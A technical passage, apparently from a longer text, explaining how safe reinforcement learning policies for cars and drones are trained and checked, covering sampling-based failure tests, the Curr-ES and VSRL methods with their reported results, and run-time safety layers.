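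Wu and colleagues tested RESPO on five driving and drone tasks in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, with uneven results. On lane following, it earned the highest reward and stayed safe from over 99.9% of starts. On a drone with twelve state variables, it stayed safe for the whole episode from only 21% of starts, compared with 81% for PPO-Lag. Wu and colleagues used RESPO as a baseline for their own method, so better tuning might have improved these figures. But a gap this large shows that including reachability in the training objective does not make a policy safe.

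### From a budget to a tolerance

Safe policy optimisation trains a network and estimates its costs from data that helped to shape it, so training alone doesn't give a developer a reliable figure for p. A sampling check estimates p by running the fixed network from new starting states. The check can reject an unsafe policy but cannot repair it.

The budget and the tolerance are therefore different numbers. Suppose a developer trains with a budget of 0.001 and then tests for a tolerance of 0.001 with 2,995 runs, none of which may fail:

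| True failure probability | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5% |
| 0.00025 | 47% |
| 0.0001 | 74% |
| 0.000017 | 95% |

A policy that uses its whole budget almost always fails the test. To pass 95% of the time, a policy needs a failure probability of at most about one sixtieth of the tolerance. The developer should train the policy with a much lower budget or allow some failures in a longer test.

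Measuring failure rates can also show that a safety method has made a policy less safe. In their sim-to-real study, Curcio and colleagues compared a standard algorithm, SAC, with a version that uses the Lagrangian method. The Lagrangian method lowered the failure rate from 13.7% to 2.6% on the cart-pole but raised it from 8.6% to 47.6% on the quadrotor. The policies earned similar rewards, so comparing rewards would not have revealed the increase.

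### Training on the failures that the check finds

The simplest way to combine safe policy optimisation with sampling checks is the loop described earlier, in which Curcio and colleagues train a policy on a small set of scenarios, check it on new random ones, add any failures to the set and repeat. In the sim-to-real version, called Curr-ES, a run passes the check if its reward is no more than a fixed percentage below the lowest reward in training, and each retraining uses smaller steps.

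The training step uses a version of the Lagrangian method. It scores each candidate network by

J − Σᵢ ( λᵢCᵢ + ½ μᵢCᵢ² )

where J is the average reward and Cᵢ the average violation of constraint i. (This is the form that applies once a constraint is violated.) The squared term, with its own weight μᵢ, punishes large violations more heavily. The averages cover only the stored scenarios on which the current policy does worst.

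This largely solves the problem of batches without a crash. Once the check has found that the braking car crashes when it starts from 49.1 m at 19.95 m/s, that start stays in the training set. If the set contains 20 scenarios, the estimated cost is at least 0.05 until the policy learns to avoid the crash, whereas random starts give an estimate of 0.00025 on average.

The loop can repair only the failures that the check finds. With the tolerance and δ both set to 1%, the check needs at least 459 runs, but that many runs have only an 11% chance of finding the corner where the car crashes. Using 2,995 runs raises the chance to 53%. A guided search for failures can supply more training cases, but the final check still has to use random scenarios.

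The loop is also not guaranteed to end. Curcio and colleagues note in *SMC-ES* that the check could keep finding new failures forever, so they stop when the computing budget runs out.

On up to 1,000 processor cores, Curr-ES took 2.5 hours for the cart-pole and 14.3 hours for the quadrotor. Training a conventional policy took about 4 and 10 hours respectively on a single core, so Curr-ES may have used 600 to 1,400 times as much processor time. Adding sensor and motor noise during training shortened the cart-pole run to 1.5 hours but lengthened the quadrotor run to 31.5 hours.

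The loss of reward seems small. On three of the six speed-limit tasks, the certified minimum rewards in *SMC-ES* were 2–6% below PPO-Lag's published averages, and on the other three they were 12–131% above them. This comparison puts *SMC-ES* at a disadvantage, because a minimum is normally lower than an average. In a related study of very small networks, Cao and colleagues found that the same loop produced usable policies where constrained reinforcement learning generally failed to learn.

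Curcio and colleagues also flew the quadrotor policies on a real drone, with a large fan as a disturbance. Both learned policies completed the course, while a linear controller with a mathematical safety certificate failed. These flights were a demonstration, and there were too few of them to estimate the failure probability.

The test of earlier versions is more informative. After the first round of Curr-ES, both quadrotor policies had passed the check on their original, smaller region of starting states. In a more detailed simulator, neither the policy trained with noise nor the one trained without it completed the course. Enlarging the region and retraining fixed this, but a certificate based only on the first simulator would have been misleading.

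### Training with formal bounds

A formal verifier is harder to use in such a loop because a failed proof does not always come with a failing run. The computed sets may simply be too loose. Wu and colleagues therefore train the policy to make the sets themselves smaller. They call their method VSRL, short for verified safe reinforcement learning:

1. Divide the start region into cells and compute an enclosure of the states that each cell can reach in the first few steps, by set propagation.
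2. Train the policy for reward, with penalties for unsafe runs and for enclosures that extend into the unsafe region.
3. Lengthen the horizon step by step, and keep returning to cells that failed or nearly failed at shorter horizons.
4. At the full horizon, group the cells that still lack a proof by the type of violation, and train a separate copy of the policy for each group.

The finished controller uses a table to find the cell containing the start state, then uses the policy that has a proof for that cell. This makes the problem much easier because no single policy needs a proof for every cell. A single policy had a proof for 99% of the start region on a driving task, but for only 75% on the twelve-variable drone task.

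Reusing results from earlier training steps keeps the computation manageable. For lane following with a 20-step horizon, it cut the time for 20 training passes on one cell from 186 seconds to 25.

Wu and colleagues compared VSRL with six constrained methods. The table shows the average reward and the number of steps for which the verifier could prove every starting state safe.

| Task | Proven steps, VSRL | Proven steps, best competitor | Reward, VSRL | Reward, best competitor |
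|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 80 | 8 | 214 | 383 |
| Driving among moving obstacles | 50 | 13 | 401 | 393 |
| 2D drone, fixed obstacles | 50 | 14 | 401 | 411 |
| 2D drone, moving obstacles | 50 | 8 | 364 | 374 |
| 3D drone | 15 | 4 | 122 | 145 |

The lost reward ranges from zero on the driving task to 44% on lane following. Part of VSRL's advantage is that its policies are easier to verify, so the competitors' short verified horizons do not necessarily mean that they crash early. On the 2D drone task with moving obstacles, for example, PPO-Lag stayed safe in 99.7% of sampled runs, but the verifier could prove only its first three steps safe.

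The 3D drone's proof covers every start, but only for 0.3 seconds of a ten-second episode. It also applies only to a model of the dynamics, a neural network with two layers of 6 to 16 units. To check the full episode, Wu and colleagues tested ten million sampled starts and found no violation on any task. If the starts were independent random draws, the zero-failure bound limits the failure probability to about 0.0000003 at 95% confidence.

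### Correcting actions at run time

A run-time safety layer checks each action before the system carries it out. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, describes two main ways to correct an unsafe action. The layer can replace it with the nearest safe one,

a_safe = the action a in A_safe(s) that minimises ‖a − π(s)‖

where A_safe(s) is the set of safe actions in state s, or it can draw new actions from a random policy until one is acceptable.

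For a car that may also accelerate, the layer can check whether g − v²/8 would still be at least zero after the step, allow the action if so, and otherwise brake at 4 m/s². Full braking keeps this quantity constant, so the car never crashes from any start where it can stop in time. The layer cannot prevent crashes from starts in the crashing corner, where even full braking is too late.

Such a layer can make modelling errors more dangerous. Suppose the policy drives fast and relies on the layer to brake at the last moment. If worn brakes deliver only 3.9 m/s², every car that begins braking at the limit crashes, whereas the original policy with the same brakes crashes from about one starting state in 800. Requiring a margin of 1.3 m, as in the earlier test for worn brakes, would prevent this at speeds up to 20 m/s.

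Few systems have such a simple formula, so most layers use learned or sampled estimates. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* rejects actions whose predicted failure probability is too high. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) trains a critic to predict the probability of staying safe for the next H steps. It uses a deliberately low estimate of this probability and adjusts the strength of the correction according to the critic's uncertainty. Because failures are rare, it stores safe and unsafe experience separately and controls how much of each it uses to train the critic.

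Learned layers can greatly reduce violations. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026), an agent navigates maps with danger zones by choosing among short sequences of actions. A critic that learned during training cut total violations by 87% compared with the same algorithm without protection, and by 83% compared with a Lagrangian version. A critic trained in advance nearly eliminated violations, because one that starts untrained can learn to prevent them only after some have occurred.

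A learned critic may not detect a danger that was missing from its training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters* (2025) gives the example of a robot that plays Jenga, a game in which players pull blocks out of a tower. The tower can fall in many ways, and most of them never occur in training. The robot needs to detect unfamiliar situations and also have a safe action to take when it does.

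Run-time filters can greatly reduce reward. In tests reported in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, one filter earned 25–72% less reward than JointSAC on four hopping and walking tasks, with an average cost of zero on three of them and 0.21 on the fourth. Layers that simulate ahead also take time at every step, which made Smith and colleagues' drone controller too slow for real use.

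A policy and its safety layer form a new closed loop, so earlier test results for the policy alone do not apply to the two together. The tester has to run both together from new starting states, with the same time limit on each decision as in real use.
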